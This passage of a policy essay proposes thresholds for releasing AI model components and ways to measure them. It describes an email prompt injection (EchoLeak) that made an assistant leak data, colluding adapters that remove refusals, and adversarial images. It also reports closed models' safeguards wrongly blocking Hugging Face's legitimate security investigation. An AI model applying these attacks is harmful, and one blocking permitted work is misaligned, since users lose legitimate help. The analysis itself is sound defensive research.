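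The three levels are also too broad to serve as thresholds for components. AL2 includes both seeing token probabilities and fine-tuning the model. Token probabilities helped Carlini and colleagues reconstruct an output layer, with little apparent harm, but fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals.

Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only closed models, and only access by outside evaluation companies and independent researchers. They also say that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their ratings are "merely indicative". They based the ratings on published research, reported incidents and consultations with experts, not on measured success rates. Google supported the project, but the paper doesn't necessarily represent Google's views.

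The limit to outside evaluators matters most for encoders. An evaluator signs a contract, and the developer can screen the evaluator's staff, log their sessions and end their access on a set date. Hurel and colleagues recommend these controls, among others, but a developer cannot apply any of them to a stranger who has downloaded a public encoder.

Other writers want more than two release options. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan et al., 2026) proposes tiers of open-weight release, with decisions based on demonstrated safety and the context of use. NTIA describes staged release as a way to reveal risks before a developer widens access. Staged release would work poorly if a developer published its encoder first and kept the language model secret. Outsiders could start preparing pictures immediately, but they could study how the whole model responds to them only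 through the developer's service.

None of the policies, laws or papers discussed so far proposes a separate access threshold for an encoder, an adapter or an output layer, though someone may have proposed one elsewhere. The idea is a natural extension of work on access, but that work supports it only indirectly. A sceptic could accept that there are many kinds of access and still doubt that regulators know enough to set a limit for each part of a model.

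### Judging the whole deployment

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models. "Weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk," they wrote, according to Help Net Security. They say it also depends on the model itself, what a company uses it for and the safeguards around it. They list 30 types of risk in five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. They recommend several layers of protection that a company can update quickly, such as input filters, output moderation, rate limits and human oversight.

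This approach is attractive for encoder attacks because the harm they do depends on the system that uses the encoder. A picture that fools an encoder does little harm in an app that sorts holiday photographs, but it could do much more in an assistant that can read a company's files and send messages. A threshold based only on the encoder would treat the two cases alike.

Hurel and colleagues describe EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers at Aim Security Labs found the weakness in early 2025. An email from outside the company contained hidden instructions. When Copilot processed the email, it followed them and leaked private data, which an attacker could send to an outside server. The attacker did not need the model's weights. The attack worked because Copilot could read untrusted messages while it also had access to private files, so no rule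 about weights or components would have prevented it.

Microsoft applies similar reasoning to reports of security flaws in its AI products. Its "inference manipulation" category covers attacks that change a model's response to a request without modifying the model. Microsoft rates these flaws by the security harm that results. An altered picture that made an assistant leak files would fit the category whether the attacker had used the true encoder, a surrogate or no encoder. The scheme usefully supplements California's reporting duty, but it only helps Microsoft decide how urgently to treat a report and doesn't require anyone to make one.

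Assessing a whole deployment is difficult in practice because the developer that publishes an encoder can't foresee every system that will use it, and the company that deploys a closed model may not know which encoder it contains. The company could test the finished system with altered images, but without the encoder's name it wouldn't know which public file would most help an attacker. A rule about whole deployments would therefore still need some information about components.

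The guidance, the first in a planned series, also doesn't yet fully cover the systems and applications around a model, which Microsoft and NVIDIA intend to discuss in later papers. In December 2026, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of testing tools it developed with Microsoft and other partners. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), the two companies' list of risks is also part of a public safety index that tests models with both harmful and legitimate requests. These tests help show whether a safeguard blocks too much, but the index compares models, not finished deployments.

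### The burden on open research

Finer rules could also make it harder to publish and study models. The best statement of this concern is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta were among the first to sign, and Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Microsoft now counts more than 270 signatories. Many have a commercial interest in open models because they build them, host them or supply the hardware.

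The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small companies use advanced models without training their own, and that competition lowers prices. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer can't control them after release or easily trace modified versions. But they oppose prohibition and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They think that outside researchers make models safer by finding weaknesses and developing safeguards, and that closed models concentrate risk in a few companies.

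The letter concerns whole models and doesn't mention rules for components, so using it to argue against such rules is an inference. I think it is a reasonable one because encoders are shared building blocks. Schlarmann and colleagues needed CLIP's public weights to train their hardened version, and other teams needed both models to show where the defence failed. If anyone who wanted to publish an encoder first had to prove that no closed system used anything similar, a university might not publish at all. The burden would fall on the university, even though the risk arose mainly from a large company's decision to build a product on a public component.

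There is also some evidence that defenders need open models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face used them to investigate the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. The safety restrictions on advanced closed models, including Claude Opus, had misclassified the company's attempts to analyse the break-in as attacks and blocked them.

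Anthropic didn't sign the letter. CBS News reports that days after the letter was published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed its claim that openness helps people build safeguards and called the opposite "at least as likely". Attackers do use the same openness. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", a term for models whose refusals have been removed. The search didn't measure harmful use, but it shows how easily people can get such models.

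The signatories' position also leaves room for narrow rules. They ask for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", and encoder attacks have worked repeatedly, at least in tests. In *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, Shivam distinguishes broad agreement that regulators shouldn't restrict open models as a category from the more demanding commitment to share security research. Google and OpenAI signed the letter but didn't join the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA formed to share such research.

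The burden on research also depends on who has to comply. A rule could require the developer of a closed system to test it with the encoder it uses, whether or not that encoder is public. The testing would then be done by the company that has the complete system and can repair it, and someone who published an encoder for research would have no obligations under the rule.

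## What would a threshold for components have to specify?

A threshold for components would have to specify ten things:

- the component and its boundary
- the kind of access
- how complete and exact a copy has to be
- the component's link to a system in use
- the best public substitute
- the attacker's resources
- the harm and how to measure it
- how several exposed parts add up
- when to review the threshold
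- what a developer must do on crossing it

If a regulator leaves out any of these, two honest developers can reach opposite conclusions about the same file.

Most of the ten have precedents, though none deals with encoders. Writers on openness have listed the parts of an AI system, and writers on marginal risk have compared new releases with what attackers already have. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines how a numerical limit can guide a company's decisions. The proposals below on partial copies, a component's link to a deployed system and a single number for what a component adds are a synthesis and do not appear in any of the policies or papers discussed so far.

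To see why each item matters, suppose a developer sells a closed assistant that reads pictures. The developer built the assistant's image encoder by further training a public one, and it wants to publish its encoder so that universities can study it. The law requires the developer to protect any component that would "substantially help" an attacker.

### The component and the access

The developer first has to know what counts as the component. Basdevant and colleagues listed components after the Columbia Convening, a 2024 meeting of more than 40 specialists on openness. Their entries for model weights cover pretrained weights, copies saved during training, versions adapted to a task, compressed and adapter weights, and the weights of reward models, which score answers during training. The list has no entry for an encoder, although they say it should vary with a model's inputs and outputs.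 It also has no entry for a safety classifier's weights, because they treat safeguards as an attribute of any part of the system. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 components, including documentation and test results, but counts all of a model's final parameters as one.

Both lists help people judge how much of a model a developer has shared, but a security rule needs finer boundaries. Otherwise, a developer could publish its encoder without the last layer and claim it hadn't published the encoder. A regulator could avoid this by defining the encoder by its function, as any part of the path from the user's picture to the vectors that the language model receives. Moving a layer to another file would then not change whether the rule covers it. Some models have no separate encoder, so the regulator would have to exclude them or write a different definition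 for them.

A threshold also has to define "access." Every customer who uploads a picture uses the encoder, so a rule about access in general would cover them all. RUSI's matrix separates querying a model from reading and changing its internals, and a rule for components must at least do the same. It should also cover a case between querying and reading. If the developer sold the encoder's embeddings as a service, customers couldn't see the weights but could alter a picture by trial and error, keeping each change that brought the picture's embedding closer to a target.

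The regulator also has to decide how good a copy must be to count as the same component. Suppose the developer publishes a compressed version of the encoder, with every weight rounded to four bits. White and colleagues accept a model's parameters "whether compressed or uncompressed", which is a sensible starting point here too. The best test for a partial or altered copy is how useful it is to an attacker. If pictures prepared on the rounded encoder fool the assistant nearly as often as those prepared on the original, the two encoders should count as the same component. Comparing their embeddings for ordinary photographs would be easier but less reliable, because attackers don't use ordinary photographs.

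### The system, the substitute and the attacker

Attackers can exploit a published encoder only if a product uses it. A rule that ignored this would make a university that published an experimental encoder run the same tests as a company that published the encoder inside its own assistant. The rule should therefore apply to a named system and distinguish three situations: the system runs an exact copy of the published encoder, it runs a version with further training, or the developer has retired the system. Further training might make the published copy less useful to an attacker, but the developer would have to measure the effect. A retired system may need no protection unless its successor inherited the encoder.

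The duty has to apply when a developer deploys a component as well as when it publishes one, because a developer could publish an encoder that no system uses and then build a product on it a year later. If the developer publicly disclosed that the product uses the encoder, attackers would know which file to download. The developer could instead report this in confidence to the regulator and to companies that build on the product.

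The best public substitute is the baseline for judging what the component adds. NTIA's account of marginal risk also leaves out any risk that already comes from public weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a procedure in which an analyst identifies the threat, describes the existing risk and defences, presents evidence of the added risk, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states the uncertainties.

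To assess the encoder, the analyst would look for the public encoder, or group of encoders, that works best as a surrogate for attacking the assistant. This choice can decide the result, because almost any encoder will look dangerous compared with a single weak surrogate. The regulator could keep a list of surrogates and attack methods that every tester must try, and let testers add better ones.

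It is also unclear whether the developer's own earlier releases should count as public substitutes. Suppose surrogates succeed in 48% of attempts, and the developer publishes three encoders in turn, each of which raises the rate by eight points. Each release stays below a ten-point limit if the developer compares it with the previous one, but together they raise the rate to 72%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this objection about whole models, calling it a "slippery slope" to judge each open release against the one before, because nobody can withdraw the earlier releases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise warns that small increases can compound into a large one.

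A regulator could respond by leaving a developer's own releases out of the baseline, at least for a few years. Leaving out other developers' releases too would go too far, because the developer would then have to guard a file that added nothing to what attackers could already download. However, if every developer counts its competitors' releases, the industry as a whole can still raise the baseline step by step. Koessler and colleagues raise a similar worry about companies that take risks because they expect their competitors to take them.

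Finally, the result depends on what the attacker can afford. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint publication of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, distinguish four types of actor:

- ordinary users, who rely on existing tools and published jailbreaks
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine
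- professional teams, who can retrain a whole model and build software around it
- well-resourced actors, whose money, data and expertise match a developer's

Tse and colleagues add that these groups interact, since a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users. Similarly, a user who couldn't prepare an altered picture might easily copy one from a website. A test that gave the attacker only an ordinary user's skills would not account for this.

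The budget should include the price of renting computers. Solaiman and colleagues point out that renting is often easier than buying, and that cloud companies give new customers free credit, which malicious people can misuse. The regulator should also specify how much the attacker is assumed to know, since an attacker who doesn't know which encoder the assistant uses can't choose the right one.

### The harm and its measure

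The developer's encoder might help someone make the assistant misdescribe a picture, give forbidden instructions or leak a customer's files. These harms differ in severity, and evidence about one is weak evidence about another, so a regulator has to name the harm before anyone can measure it. Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold by the likelihood and severity of a stated type of harm, and an attack success rate bears only on the likelihood.

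To be comparable, two success rates also have to measure the same thing. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give the example of a medical trial in which more patients survive two years on a new treatment than survive three years on the old one, which doesn't show that the new treatment is better. For attacks on AI systems, they ask for the same definition of success, the same range of goals and comparable conditions. They leave out attacks that need a model's weights, because these require a different set-up, but their argument applies just as well to comparing two encoders.

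The choice of judge can change the result considerably. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) used two automatic judges to assess an attack on Google's Gemma 2 model. The attack raised the share of harmful answers from 25% to 90% (65 points) according to one judge and from 3% to 48% (45 points) according to the other.

The number of tries can also change how much access to the true encoder appears to help an attacker. Suppose an altered picture works 20% of the time if the attacker prepares it on the true encoder and 10% of the time if they use a surrogate. With one try, the true encoder adds ten percentage points. If the attacker can make ten independent tries and needs only one success, the rates are 89% and 65%, a difference of 24 points. With 50 tries, both rates are close to 100% and the difference is half a point. All three differences are correct, so a developer that could choose the number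 of tries could choose whether to cross the threshold.

Once the regulator has set these conditions, a tester can measure the access gain, which is the success rate with the component minus the success rate with the best public substitute.

In an invented example, the developer prepares 200 pictures using its true encoder, and 124 make the assistant do what the attacker wants. It prepares another 200 using the best surrogate, and 96 succeed. The success rates are 62% and 48%, so the access gain is 14 percentage points.

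Another 400 attempts would give a slightly different answer. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of attempts with each encoder, the usual 95% interval is:

gain ± 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n]

Here the gain is 14 ± 9.7 points, or about 4 to 24, so the encoder could be on either side of a ten-point threshold. The regulator must decide who has the burden of proof. If the developer has to show that the gain is below ten points, it can't publish, because the gain may be as high as 24. It can publish if the regulator has to show that the gain is above ten, because the gain may be as low as 4.

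Koessler and colleagues describe the underlying choice as a trade-off between false negatives, where a dangerous activity goes ahead, and false positives, where a rule blocks a harmless one. The choice also affects how carefully developers test. They have a reason to run more attempts if uncertainty counts against them, and to stop early if it counts in their favor. Since nobody can take back published weights, it seems right to count uncertainty against the developer when the harm is severe. The case for doing so is much weaker when the worst result is minor, such as a wrong caption.

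About 750 attempts with each encoder would narrow the interval to five points either way. If the gain stayed at 14 points, the interval would run from 9 to 19, which would still include a gain of ten. Ruling that out would take about 1,170 attempts with each encoder.

The developer can get a more precise estimate by using the same pairs of starting pictures and targets with both encoders. Suppose that, of 200 pairs, the attack succeeds on 84 with both encoders, 40 only with the true one, 12 only with the surrogate and 64 with neither. The totals are still 124 and 96, but a paired calculation gives an interval of about 7 to 21 points for the difference. Pairing narrows the interval because some pairs are easy or hard whichever encoder the attacker uses.

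None of these intervals accounts for a bad judge or a better surrogate that nobody tried. If the developer tries 20 surrogates and keeps the one with the highest score, luck probably raised that score a little, which makes the gain look too small. The developer can avoid this by choosing the surrogate on one set of pictures and measuring its success on another.

The ten-point limit in the example is arbitrary. To justify a limit, a regulator would have to connect it to actual harm, for instance with a rough calculation:

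extra harm per year = attempts per year × access gain × harm per success

With 1,000 attempts a year, a gain of 14 percentage points means 140 extra successes. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the system can do. The calculation leaves out any new attackers the published encoder attracts.

For whole models, Koessler and colleagues similarly recommend that companies use risk estimates to help set capability limits, then rely mainly on those limits because capabilities are easier to measure. For components, a limit on access gain could replace the capability limit. They also advise stating increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. By the same reasoning, the developer should report a gain of 14 points, not a 29% increase in the attacker's success.

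### Several exposed parts

If the developer publishes the encoder this year and the projector next year, testing each part alone can miss what an attacker could do with both. Limits for separate parts also have to be stricter than a limit for the whole system. Koessler and colleagues describe a precedent from US rocket launches. Regulators once limited the risk from explosive debris, toxic release and blast pressure to 30 in a million each. When they switched to a single limit for all three together, they set it at 100 in a million.

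For parts that an attacker only reads, one extra test can be enough, in which the developer gives the tester the new part together with everything outsiders already have. An attacker can ignore a file that doesn't help, so a skilled attacker with all the parts should do at least as well as one with any smaller selection. The baseline would be the best attack without any of the developer's parts.

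This shortcut doesn't work for adapters, because an adapter acts on the model when someone loads it. Ding trained pairs of adapters that were harmless separately and harmful together. One imitated Shakespeare's style and the other solved math problems, and each had less than 0.5% as many weights as the base model. Ding rewarded each adapter, when loaded alone, for doing its task and refusing harmful requests, and rewarded the pair for complying with them.

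On the AdvBench set of harmful requests, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B gave no harmful answers with either adapter alone. With both, it gave harmful answers to 100% of the requests according to one judge and 91% according to the other. The requests didn't have to include a secret phrase. Adding an unrelated coding adapter to either half of a similar pair for Llama 3 didn't produce the effect, so testers would have had to load the right two adapters together to find it. Safe LoRA, the method for correcting adapters described earlier, didn't clearly separate Ding's adapters from ordinary ones either.

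To rule out such a combination, a repository with 10,000 adapters would have to test almost 50 million pairs and about 167 billion sets of three. It could reasonably concentrate on adapters that the same person uploads or recommends using together, but a careful attacker could avoid those tests by using two accounts.

### Review and consequences

Measurements of access gain go out of date. A better public encoder lowers the gain, while a new attack that makes better use of the true encoder raises it. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest the affected components after any material change in training data, later training, architecture, tools or how they release the model. They also recommend periodic reviews of whether the general rise in capabilities has shifted the right threshold. A component rule should also require a review when someone publishes a much stronger attack or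 reuses the component in another system.

A review can't undo a release. If the developer finds a year later that its published encoder now gives a gain of 30 points, it can only replace the encoder in the assistant or add safeguards there. The duty to review therefore has to stay with whoever runs the system.

The regulator also has to specify what happens when a component crosses the threshold. Otherwise, the developer could measure a large gain, file the result and publish anyway. According to Koessler and colleagues, the consequence could be something short of a ban, such as requiring the company to run deeper tests, notify its board or ask a regulator for permission. Many industries use two thresholds. Above the upper one, the risk is unacceptable. Between the two, a company must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth.

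Tse and colleagues similarly sort open models into three zones. Models in the green zone can be released in full, those in the yellow zone can have a restricted or staged release, and those in the red zone can't be released until their developers have evaluated them again. They give the language model GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Vetted security partners examined it first, wider access through an API followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

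Staging could work for the encoder as well. Universities could study it under contract while the developer prepared a different encoder for the assistant. After the switch, the developer could publish the old encoder, but it would have to measure the gain again first, because attacks prepared on the old encoder may still work on the new one.

### An adapter and a missing layer

The same ten items apply to very different components. The table fills them in for a jailbreak adapter for a public language model and for a language model whose developer publishes every layer except one.

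| Item | Jailbreak adapter | Model with one layer withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The adapter, alone or merged into the base model | The published layers |
| Access | Downloading and loading it | Reading the published layers and querying the full model |
| Completeness | Any version that still removes refusals | Which layer is missing, not how many weights |
| Linked system | Every version of the base model on which it works | The full model in service |
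| Public substitute | Another jailbreak adapter, or one the attacker trains | The best public model, trained further on the full model's answers |
| Attacker | A user who can run the model but not train it | A team that can train a replacement layer |
| Harm and measure | Share of harmful requests that the model answers | Share of the full model's score that the copy reaches |
| Other parts | Adapters that people may load with it | Related public models and anything the API reveals |
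| Review | When the base model or the public adapters change | When a related model or the missing layer becomes public |
| Consequence | The repository refuses or removes it | The developer withholds other layers or publishes fewer |

How much a jailbreak adapter adds depends almost entirely on what the user could use instead. As described earlier, someone else's adapter adds little for a skilled attacker but may add a lot for a user who can't train one. Even for that user, if a public adapter already gets answers to 95% of harmful requests, the next one can add at most five percentage points. A repository that judged adapters only by this gain would have to remove the first one but could keep later ones. Laws based on purpose, such as the British offences, avoid this result.

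In the Llama2-7B experiments described earlier, the effect of exposing all but one layer depended on which layer was withheld. Exposing every layer except the last raised the copy's performance from 25.9% to 86.5% of the original's, while exposing every layer except the first did not raise it at all.

These figures compare the exposed layers with a poor substitute, a model that starts from random numbers. If a public model could already reach 80% of the original's performance, the exposed layers would add only 6.5 points with the last layer hidden. The developer might still object to losing its product, but that is a commercial harm, not a risk to the public.

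### Where access gain fails

Access gain is least useful for rare and severe harms. Suppose none of 200 attempts succeeds with either encoder. The measured gain is zero, but the true success rate with the developer's encoder could still be about 1.5%, since at that rate all 200 attempts would fail about one time in 20. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the developer would need about 30,000 attempts without a success. US aviation allows no more than one failure in a billion flight hours for faults that would prevent a safe flight and landing, and a developer could not check a limit that low by counting attacks.

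For harms like these, analysts have to estimate risk in several steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical rates, past incidents and expert judgement, and then estimates how much the models add. An analyst could estimate the risk added by a component in the same way. But Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates for advanced AI are still highly unreliable, partly because there have been few incidents to learn from.

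The measure also can't account for attacks that nobody has invented. A small gain today means only that known attacks benefit little from access to the true encoder. NTIA similarly points out that most research on whole models examines those that are already public, so it can provide little support for claims about future models.

Combinations across companies are harder still, because a developer can test its own components together but can't test them with every model that other companies publish. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) had an attacker split a harmful task into pieces. A capable model with good safety training solved the difficult but innocent pieces, and a weaker model without that training did the easy but malicious ones. Together the models produced harmful outputs, including vulnerable code and manipulative posts,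 at much higher rates than either did alone.

### Objections

Computing would be a minor cost. In the encoder attacks on Qwen2.5-VL, preparing one picture took about 100 seconds. At that speed, one processor would take about 11 hours to prepare the 400 pictures in the worked example, and about 42 hours to prepare 1,500. Labor would cost more, because someone has to search for good surrogates, check the judge's decisions and repeat the work for each harm and each version of the system. A large company could easily afford this, but a university might not be able to.

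False precision is a more serious problem. A gain of "14 points" looks like a property of the encoder, but it depends on the attack, the judge, the number of tries and the chosen surrogate. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of how people might misuse open models and found the analysis of marginal risk incomplete in six. Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve. That is good advice for access gain too, and it favours responses such as further testing or a delay over an automatic ban.

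Developers could also manipulate the result. Koessler and colleagues warn that thresholds give companies a reason to produce low estimates. A developer could easily do so here by putting less effort into attacking its assistant with the true encoder than with the surrogates. Outside testers could prevent this if they had the encoder and enough time. Splitting the encoder into two releases wouldn't help the developer if it had to test each new part together with the parts already public.

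Lost access for researchers is the downside of withholding a component that is hardest to measure. Casper and colleagues note that releasing the weights of DeepSeek-R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. A university can't estimate what it would have learnt from an encoder that a company withheld. Access under contract would preserve some of this research, but the company would choose the researchers. I think this loss of access is a good reason to set the threshold high for mild harms.

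### Testing the system as if the component were public

A simpler rule would skip the subtraction. The developer would give testers the encoder's weights, let them attack the finished assistant, and check whether the harm stayed within an acceptable limit. Tse and colleagues recommend similar tests for open models, to find the worst that someone with full access to the weights could do. Applying the idea to one part of a closed system extends their proposal.

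This rule needs no list of public substitutes, and a developer can't pass by choosing a convenient substitute. It also depends less on whether the encoder stays secret. An assistant that is safe against an attacker who has its encoder will probably remain safe if the encoder leaks or a better surrogate appears, at least against the attacks the testers tried.

The two rules can give different results. Suppose an acceptable system lets no more than 20% of attacks succeed. In the worked example, the assistant fails badly, since 62% of attacks succeed. It would fail even if attackers lacked the true encoder, because attacks using surrogates succeed 48% of the time. A developer that looked only at the gain might spend its time guarding the encoder instead of repairing the assistant. Now suppose attacks succeed 18% of the time with the true encoder and 5% with the best surrogate. The gain of 13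 points is above the ten-point threshold, but the assistant meets the 20% limit, so there is little reason to keep the encoder from researchers.

For components of hosted systems, the simpler rule therefore seems the better starting point. Access gain becomes useful when a system fails and its developer can't repair it quickly, because the gain indicates whether keeping the component secret would help in the meantime. Under the simpler rule, the regulator would still have to specify the harm, the attacker's resources, the number of tries, the review dates and the consequences. The only item it could leave out is the substitute, which is probably the hardest to get right.

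The simpler rule doesn't work for every component. When someone shares a jailbreak adapter for a public model, users run it on their own machines, so no operator can test or repair the system. The rule also fails for a withheld layer. Testing the system as if that layer were public would mean treating the whole model as public, which is what the developer withheld the layer to prevent.
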